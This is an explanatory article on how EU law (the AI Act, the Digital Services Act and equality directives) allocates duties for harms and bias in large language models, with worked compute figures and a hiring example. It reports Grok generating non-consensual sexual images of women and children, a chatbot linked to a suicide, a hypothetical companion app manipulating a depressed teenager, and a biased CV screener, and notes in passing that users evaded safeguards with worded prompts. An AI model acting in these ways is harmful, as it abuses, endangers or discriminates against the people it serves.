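# EU Regulation of AI and the Harms of Large Language Models

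## How EU law divides responsibility for a language model

The European Union regulates large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly through the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU first amended it in July 2026. Other EU laws also apply. Equality law matters when an employer uses a model to choose between applicants, and copyright and data protection law matter when a company collects text to train one. Platform and product liability law cover some of what happens after a model is released.

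A model can do harm through what it writes and how it treats people. A harmful output may be illegal, may result from a practice that the AI Act bans, or may be lawful but still abusive, demeaning or dangerous. Bias is a measurable difference in how a model treats or describes groups. Discrimination is a narrower legal term for less favourable treatment, or an unjustified particular disadvantage, on a ground that EU law protects, such as sex or ethnic origin.

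The AI Act divides responsibility for a language model by giving separate duties to the developer, the company that turns the model into a product, and the organisation that uses the product at work.

### How a language model is made

A developer starts with pretraining. It assembles a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains a neural network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely next time. The network learns rules of grammar and facts about the world because they help with prediction, without anyone writing them in.

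*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) contrasts newer models with older machine learning, where engineers needed a new annotated dataset and a new model for every task. The newer models' behaviour emerges from the training data, so the data matter more than the design of the network. Models also learn bias and abuse from the data. A network trained on many sentences in which nurses are women and engineers are men will reproduce that pattern in its predictions, and one trained on insults can produce them.

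A newly pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer trains it on example conversations and ratings of its answers so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. This can remove much harmful output, but it can also add bias, because the people who write the examples and rate the answers have their own preferences. Finally, a company releases the model in a product with an interface, standing instructions and usually filters on its inputs and outputs. A badly written instruction at this stage, such as "prefer candidates like our current staff", can cause discrimination by a model that had previously shown little.

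Developers can intervene at each of these stages, as EU legislators have acknowledged. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, output controls, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The list is meant only to stop AI systems from generating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, and it creates no general duty to clean training text. Safeguards applied at later stages can also fail. Gstrein and colleagues note that users have got around built-in protections with specially worded prompts.

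The official texts are less consistent about where bias comes from. In its overview of the Act, the European Commission states that AI systems "do not create or reproduce bias", but shortly afterwards it asks for representative datasets to limit biases "embedded in the model". The amending regulation is the better guide. Its ninth recital (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) says that harmful biases can arise in models as well as in systems, and that deployers can cause them too.

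### Model and system

The Act separates the trained network from the product around it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

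A model becomes a system only when someone adds components, such as a user interface. The network behind ChatGPT is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. ChatGPT is also a general-purpose AI system because it keeps the model's ability to serve many purposes, unlike a tool that only ranks CVs. AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, have no category of their own. The European Commission treats them as systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply.

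The AI Act's strict rules for high-risk uses apply to AI systems rather than models, and a system's intended purpose decides whether it is high-risk. A language model has no fixed purpose, so its developer does not come under these rules merely because a customer might use the model to sort job applications. The developer is instead subject to a separate chapter of the Act, written for models.

### From developer to employer

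Suppose a company in California trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet to customers in the EU. The company is the model provider because it developed the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. It would also be the provider if it had someone else develop the model, and its location makes no difference. "Placing on the market" means the first supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes supply through programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications. A free open-source release can count too, though providers of such models are exempt from some duties unless the model presents systemic risk.

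A software firm in Lyon builds a CV-ranking tool on this model and sells it under its own brand. The firm is a system provider and, because its tool integrates a model, also a downstream provider. A bank in Frankfurt uses the tool to shortlist applicants. The bank is the deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional purposes. The European Commission illustrates these roles with almost the same example, in which a bank uses a CV-screening tool made by another company.

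The Californian company must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give system providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy on EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. These duties require the company to document and disclose, but none of them sets a standard for how the model ranks men and women.

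These standards apply first to the firm in Lyon. The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so the firm must manage risks, examine its data for bias under Article 10, design the tool for human oversight, and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. The firm cannot do all of this without help from the model's supplier in California. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. It exempts many suppliers of free and open-source components from this obligation, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

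The bank must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent staff, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at the workplace.

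A company can change roles, sometimes without meaning to. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank replaced the tool from Lyon with a general chatbot set up to rank its applicants, the third condition would appear to apply, and the bank would take on a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the bank with all the duties and no right to assistance under this article.

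By contrast, an employer that only buys its staff licences for a model already on the market is not the model's provider, and the European Commission does not expect it to verify the model's compliance. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that one actor can hold several roles at once, as the Californian developer would if it sold its own hiring tool. Even a model that a company keeps in-house may be on the market in the legal sense if its use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

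### The compute indicators

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, so the Commission published guidelines with an indicative one in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so presents systemic risk. The provider of such a model must assess and mitigate that risk.

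Engineers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The estimate is rough, but it is accurate enough to show whether most models fall above or below a legal compute threshold.

For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²², which is 16% below the lower indicator. The model would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach it. The European Commission states that the figure is not an absolute rule. A model below it still counts as general-purpose if it is general and competent enough, and a model above it may not count if it lacks generality, as would presumably be the case for one that could only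 transcribe speech. According to the interpretation in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also cover small variants whose larger parent model met the test.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. The model clearly counts as general-purpose, and its training compute is 63% of the systemic-risk threshold. Its provider has the basic duties and need not notify anyone, unless the Commission designates the model as presenting systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or impact.

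With 400 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the presumption applies. Training would cross the 10²⁵ threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, but the provider cannot wait until then to notify the Commission. It must do so within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold, and the Commission expects providers to make the estimate before a large pretraining run begins.

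The legal count includes more than this formula does. Providers may choose their own method, and the guidelines offer one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware, but they must include the compute they spent generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to keep track of that compute. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. It cannot cite its safety measures, because the Commission considers that mitigation does not remove the underlying risk. The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its argument.

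One advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it in advance. But it is a poor guide to harmful or biased output, because two models of the same size get the same number whether or not anyone removed abusive text from their training data.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If the firm in Lyon fine-tunes that model on a billion tokens of old hiring records, it uses about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The firm could therefore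 teach the model a strong preference for male applicants without becoming a model provider. Its responsibility would come entirely from its role as provider of the hiring tool.

When the original developer modifies a model, the Commission treats all versions from the same large pretraining run as one model, even if they are marketed under different names.

Neither figure appears to have changed since. The Commission still gave both in April 2026, and neither the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) nor the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lists a new threshold among the amendments. The Commission can still adjust the 10²⁵ figure by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The 10²³ figure appears only in the Commission's own guidelines.

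### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, published on 21 April 2021, included none of this. It sorted AI systems by use, from banned practices through high-risk uses to those with no obligations, and a model without a specific use is hard to classify this way. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while legislators were considering the proposal, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

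According to Gstrein and colleagues, Parliament's draft of 14 June 2023 was the first to take full account of these models. It defined "foundation models" and sought to impose duties along the whole supply chain, so that developers would address harms such as language biases early, whatever the final application. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged this approach that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The final text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". It required providers of such models generally to document them, but required risk assessment only for the most capable models. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states approved it on 21 May.

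### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply. Many of the national arrangements for supervision were also behind schedule. The Commission proposed a delay and other changes. Parliament adopted the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council agreed on 29 June. The amendments appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

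| Actor | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers and deployers of any AI system | Respect the original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Providers and deployers of any AI system | Respect the new ban on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Model providers | Documentation, information for system providers, copyright policy, public summary; risk duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models on the market before that date |
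| Model providers | Commission can enforce these duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of chatbots and content generators | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark or disclose AI-generated content | 2 August 2026; providers of older generators have until 2 December 2026 to mark output |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Full high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
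| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Full high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |

Older models and systems get more time than the table suggests. Because all versions from one pretraining run count as the same model, a release that looks new in late 2026 may legally be a model from before August 2025, with until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders may be unable to tell, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of training. For older high-risk systems in the private sector, the extra time has no end date. A CV-ranking tool already on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The bank in Frankfurt could therefore use an unaltered tool from 2026 for years without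 the AI Act's high-risk duties applying. Its applicants would rely mainly on equality law for protection against discrimination.

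## Which harmful outputs EU law forbids

The duties described so far depend on a company's role and its product's purpose, and few of them concern what a model writes or draws. EU law forbids some outputs because the content is illegal whoever produces it, and others because they result from a practice that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. Much other harmful output is lawful, including most insults, crude stereotypes and reckless advice, and the AI Act sets no general standard for it.

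### Illegal content

The Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, defines illegal content as any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity, breaches EU law or a national law compatible with EU law. The AI Act does not define the term. Whether a text is illegal therefore depends on other laws, many of them national laws on threats, defamation, terrorism or hate speech, so the same text can be illegal in one member state and lawful in another.

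A 2008 EU framework decision sets a common minimum for hate speech law. It requires every member state to criminalise intentional public incitement to violence or hatred against a group, or a member of one, on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. States may restrict the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The decision does not cover hatred of women, gay people or disabled people, though many national laws do.

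These offences concern human conduct. Someone who asks a chatbot for a text calling for violence against Jews, and then posts it, can be guilty of incitement. The company behind the chatbot usually would not be, because a reply to one user is not public and the company did not intend it. Child sexual abuse material, by contrast, can be illegal even if nobody shares it, because a 2011 directive requires member states to punish its production and possession.

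### No general standard for lawful output

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a closed list of practices, and Article 50 requires labels. Nothing in the Act, including the duties of model providers, requires a chatbot to be polite, accurate or free of stereotypes.

Freedom of expression is one likely reason EU law has no general ban on demeaning text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains at some length in its recitals why even a ban on fake nude images is a justified interference with that freedom, and calls the new bans "closely tailored". The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without consent, and providers of systems built for other purposes need only take reasonable and adequate precautions. A general ban on demeaning text probably could not meet the same test, because the same slur can appear in a threat, a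 novel and a dataset for training moderators, and a rule about words alone would treat all three alike.

Developers can still train their models to refuse such requests, but the AI Act does not generally stop a company from relaxing its own usage policy.

### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people

Two of the original bans can apply to a conversation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or subliminal ones, which people cannot consciously perceive. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

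The distortion can be the system's objective or merely its effect. Under Recital 29 of the Act, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to a language model, which may have picked up a manipulative style from its training without anyone choosing it. The Commission takes a broad view in its guidelines on prohibited practices. It gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot, meant to encourage healthy habits, that exploits users' weaknesses and steers them into dangerous exercise. In the Commission's view, the ban can apply even if the provider never intended this behaviour. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the EU.

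Significant harm means a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and it can build up over time. A sales chatbot that flatters a customer into buying a slightly more expensive phone would probably not cause significant harm, but one that invents a deadline to talk a customer into a ruinous loan might. Recital 29 also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, and ordinary persuasion, including common and legitimate advertising.

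Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Again the objective or effect must be to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. But a regulator need not identify a manipulative technique or prove that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. A chatbot that exploits a grieving or lonely adult would come under this ban only if the person also fitted one of the listed grounds. Otherwise a regulator would have to prove manipulation.

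Neither ban contains an express defence for a provider that took reasonable precautions. Under the weaker protection in Recital 29, intention to distort behaviour may not be presumed where the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. Records of testing would help a provider argue this, but not much if the tests had revealed the problem and the provider released the chatbot anyway.

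Both bans apply to systems rather than models, but developers of the most capable models must separately assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The 2026 amendments added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Neither requires evidence that anyone was harmed. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must relate to the generation or manipulation itself, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to a synthetic one. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as the 2011 directive defines it.

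Under the recitals, whether a depiction counts as realistic depends on the person's face, voice or body, so a credible nude of a politician standing on the moon would qualify despite the setting. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies would not. The ban also leaves out realistic pictures that show someone partly undressed without revealing intimate parts or sexual activity. It doesn't cover changing the background or brightness of an existing nude photograph, but it does cover editing the photograph to show more of the body.

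The ban on intimate material appears to apply little to pure text. An explicit story about a real colleague may be defamation or harassment, but it is hard to describe as material similar to images, video and audio. For language models, the new rules matter mainly when the product can also make pictures or sound.

A provider may not supply a system intended to generate the prohibited material. If such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of a general system without significant technical modification, the provider may supply that system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. These must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the provider observes or learns about from reports. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably able to prevent such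 output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

Suppose an image tool refuses requests for naked pictures of a named person but complies when asked to show that person in transparent clothes. If other users can reproduce the result, a provider that knows about it can no longer rely on its word filter. A single failure that nobody can reproduce would be a much weaker case against the provider.

Open models are a harder case because users can retrain them to stop refusing. The regulation does not define what counts as a significant technical modification, and according to its recitals, the corrective measures a provider can reasonably take depend partly on how it released the system. On 2 December, the Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

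The test for deployers is narrower, since they breach the ban only if they use a system in order to produce the prohibited material. Producing it by accident is not a breach, and neither is lawfully using a tool that lacks safeguards. Private users are not deployers, so a teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not breach Article 5, and such cases are left to criminal law. By June 2027 member states must make it an offence to create and publish fake sexually explicit images of someone without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

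For child sexual abuse material, the ban also does not apply where national law recognises that someone acted with a legitimate right, for example in a police investigation or when testing a system's safeguards. A company must therefore check national law before testing its own model for this material. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, the international network of hotlines for reporting such material, Parliament and Council provisionally agreed in June 2026 to revise the directive that defines it. The revision, which legislators still have to adopt formally, addresses AI-generated material and systems specifically designed or adapted to produce it.

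The law firm Cooley notes that the new bans have no exemption for systems already on the market. The high-risk rules do exempt some older products.

### What labels add

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, for example with a watermark or signed metadata, as far as technically feasible. Standard editing aids that do not substantially alter the user's material are exempt. Deployers must disclose the use of AI in deepfakes and in text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

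The Act's transparency rules let people judge where content came from. They help against impersonation and fabricated news, which do harm when people believe the content is genuine. They do much less for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude image of her, since a watermark does not prevent the humiliation. Likewise, a distressed user may already know that the harmful encouragement they are receiving comes from a machine. According to Recital 137, compliance with the transparency rules does not indicate that a system's output is lawful.

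The Commission made the same point when the new bans began to apply. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that neither removing such images afterwards nor being transparent about them was nearly enough.

### When the Digital Services Act reaches a chatbot

The Digital Services Act regulates intermediaries, including hosting services, which store information that users provide. Online platforms, such as social networks, are hosting services that also spread this information to the public. Hosts are generally not liable for illegal content if they do not know about it, or if they act quickly to remove it once they do. Platforms must have procedures for notices and complaints.

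This scheme does not fit chatbots' answers well. The company's own system composes the answer, so the company is not simply storing someone else's words and would have difficulty claiming a host's protection from liability. But a chatbot that only answers users in private may not be an online platform, in which case the duties of platforms do not apply to it either. The position changes when a chatbot posts its replies on a social network or searches the web.

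The Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, fundamental rights and mental wellbeing. Some of these risks involve lawful content. However, the duty is to manage risk across the whole service, so a single offensive answer does not breach it.

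The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive this status. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. These duties did not yet apply in early December 2026.

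ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act rests on its web search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites 159.1 million EU users of that function, about three and a half times the threshold. Many conversations never involve a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and its decision does not appear to separate search from ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment could still cover ordinary chat, because Article 34 also applies to a service's "related systems". They also argue that it could be covered because the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT finds, ranks and cites. Neither argument has been tested. If both failed, the assessment might not cover a dangerous answer written without a web search, even though it would cover the same answer with links.

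The AI Act now connects its rules to those of the Digital Services Act. Its amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence to apply the AI Act to systems that are, or form part of, very large platforms or search engines. For these systems, the risk assessment under the Digital Services Act comes first, but the AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act separately.

### The Grok image case

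Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok in a short public message to alter a photograph of a real person. Grok generated images of women and children undressed or in sexual poses, and X displayed them. On 7 January 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that new images of minors and well-known women were still appearing (Jaruszewski, 2026, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*).

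The next day the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. In mid-January xAI announced technical restrictions on image generation. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's functions in the EU.

Despite the restrictions, the magazine Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June. People were also openly sharing guides to getting round the restrictions.

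X never mentioned Grok as a risk in three annual risk reports, according to the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission has not yet ruled on this. If it agrees with her, OpenAI will find it harder to leave ordinary chats out of its own assessment, since the same phrase in Article 34 applies to both companies.

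Vergnolle also writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number comes from an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample and counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Some of the images may therefore not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Similarly, the ban on intimate images of adults would not cover a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she found it degrading.

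On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the case, Vergnolle still described its outcome as open. She doubts that the EU needed new bans when it had not enforced its existing rules. Her criticism is fair in the case of X. But many "nudification" services, which exist to make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, are websites far too small for the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's ban applies to them whatever their size.

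Enforcing the ban on nudification tools will take time. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular such sites remained accessible in the EU, though one day is too soon to judge the ban. On 2 December the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find these services, what they were doing to stop the tools from spreading.

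### A joke, a conversation and a picture

If a user asks a chatbot for a joke about Roma people in a private chat and the joke portrays them as thieves, the reply is almost certainly lawful. It is demeaning, but it is not public incitement, and it has not steered anyone into a harmful decision, so the Article 5 bans do not apply either. If the user posts the joke, its legality depends on national law. France punishes public insults on racial grounds even without incitement, while a state that had adopted only the 2008 minimum would need to prove incitement to hatred or violence. If an employer's chatbot tells such jokes to staff, equality law may treat them as harassment, but the AI Act would still require only that the staff know they are talking to a machine.

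Encouragement of self-harm is harder to classify. In 2023 a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza on the app Chai, and his widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he would still be alive without them. Some national laws punish inciting another person to suicide, but they generally apply to people who act with intent. Under the AI Act, the harm would clearly be significant, but it would be harder to establish that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and that this affected the person's decision.

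A companion app whose maker has tuned it to keep users talking might tell a depressed 15-year-old that only the app understands him, discourage him from speaking to his parents and go along with his plans to hurt himself. A regulator would have a good case under both bans, and the user's age would make exploitation of vulnerability easier to prove. A general chatbot that gives one terrible answer late in a long conversation, despite training and filters meant to prevent it, is less likely to fall under either ban. Its answer could be just as dangerous to the person reading it but still lawful under the AI Act. If the chatbot were ChatGPT, then from January 2027 OpenAI would have to consider risks to minors and mental wellbeing, at least for the parts of the service that the designation covers.

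Whether EU law forbids a sexualised picture of a real person depends on small differences in the image and how it was made. If an app designed for the purpose makes a photorealistic nude of an adult colleague without her consent, that is a banned practice and the app's provider is in breach. If a general image tool made the same picture, the provider's liability would depend on how easily others could reproduce it and how good the safeguards were. The ban does not cover a crude cartoon or a realistic picture of her in underwear that covers her intimate parts. Either might still violate her rights to her image or privacy under national law, which the 2026 amendments expressly leave intact. If the person in the nude image were 15, the AI Act's ban on child sexual abuse material would apply even if she had consented, and the user could face prosecution for making or keeping the picture even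 if he never showed it to anyone.

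## What counts as discrimination by a language model, and how it is measured

EU equality law applies to how employers, landlords, shops and other service providers treat people. An employer can break it by using a discriminatory shortlist of job candidates, even if the wording is polite. A chatbot that insults an entire nation may not break it, because the law protects people only on certain grounds and in certain areas of life.

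### Grounds and areas of life

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground and gives examples, including sex, ethnic origin, language, religion, political opinion, disability and age. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) treats the list as closed, but the words "such as" before it suggest that it is open. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Lawyers disagree about how far a private person can rely on it against a private company.

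A rejected job applicant would therefore normally rely on the national laws that implement EU directives. *Fairness in AI* (2024), an overview of law and algorithms, counts four directives on discrimination. They cover different grounds in different areas of life:

| Ground | Work | Goods and services | Education | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including housing | Yes | 2000/43 |
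| Sex | Yes | Yes, except the content of media and advertising | No | 2006/54 and 2004/113 |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | 2000/78 |

"Work" includes recruitment, pay, dismissal and vocational training. The directives apply if a bank's model refuses a customer a loan because she is of Turkish origin or because she is a woman, but not if it refuses her because she is 70 or gay. In those cases she depends on national law. Many countries protect more characteristics than the EU does. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) notes that some national lists are much longer than the EU's, and French law includes a person's place of residence and ability to speak a language other than French.

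The Charter lists political opinion as a protected ground, but none of the four directives does. A chatbot that favours one political party is biased but does not discriminate under these directives, even though it may influence many voters. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, define communication bias as the systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives in a model's output. They find that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act often address this bias only as a by-product of other rules.

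The directives bind employers, landlords and sellers in both the public and private sectors. In the example from the first section, they bind the Frankfurt bank, which ranks CVs with a Lyon firm's tool built on a Californian company's model. The bank cannot excuse itself by blaming the software, because direct discrimination does not require intent. The Californian company has no relationship with the applicants and would seldom be a defendant. The directives apply to it when it is itself an employer or service provider, for instance when it offers its own chatbot to the public.

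### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably, on a protected ground, than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. If the bank's tool gives a CV a lower score under the name Ayşe Yılmaz than under the name Anna Schmidt, and the bank rejects Yılmaz because of that score, this is a fairly simple case of direct discrimination. An employer can hardly ever justify such treatment. The main exception is a genuine occupational requirement, such as a theatre's need for a woman to play a female role, though the rules on age allow employers more justifications.

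Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice would put people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. For example, a tool that gives higher scores for unbroken employment will tend to mark down women who took time off to raise children. The employer would have to explain why it needs unbroken employment, and why a less harmful criterion, such as total years of experience, would not work as well.

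It is often unclear whether a language model has discriminated directly or indirectly. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit et al., 2026) describes a screening system that Amazon developed and then dropped. The system had learned from past hiring to penalise terms and experiences more common among women, although its designers had not told it to prefer men. The Court of Justice has held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. Penalising the phrase "women's chess club" comes close to this, unlike penalising a career break. A model may rely on thousands of word patterns that fall between these two examples. An employer would have good reason to call them all indirect discrimination, which it could then try to justify.

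Combinations of grounds are harder still. A tool might be fair on average to women and to applicants of Turkish origin, but mark down women of Turkish origin. Meding describes the Court's position on such intersectional discrimination as unsettled. In a 2016 case about a pension scheme, the Court declined to find discrimination on age and sexual orientation combined when it had found none on either ground alone.

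### What a rejected applicant must show

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the bank, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%). A woman who was not shortlisted goes to court.

Under the directives, she need only establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The bank must then prove that it did not discriminate. For direct discrimination, her best evidence would be a paired test, in which someone submits her CV many times under her own name and under a man's. For indirect discrimination, she would rely on the rates.

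The women's rate is 12 percentage points lower than the men's, or 60% of it. If the tool's choices were unrelated to sex and to everything correlated with it, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one in 200 such rounds of hiring. With only 50 applicants of each sex, and 15 men and 9 women shortlisted, the rates would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about one time in six. The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on which rates are compared. The women's success rate is 40% lower than the men's, but their rejection rate, 82% against 70%, is only 17% higher.

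In 1978, US agencies adopted guidelines that treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. The bank's figures would fail that test. EU law sets no such threshold. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, the Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring two years' service before employees could claim unfair dismissal. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women met it, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The bank's gap is much wider in relative terms, so a court would probably take it seriously, even though it comes from a single round of hiring.

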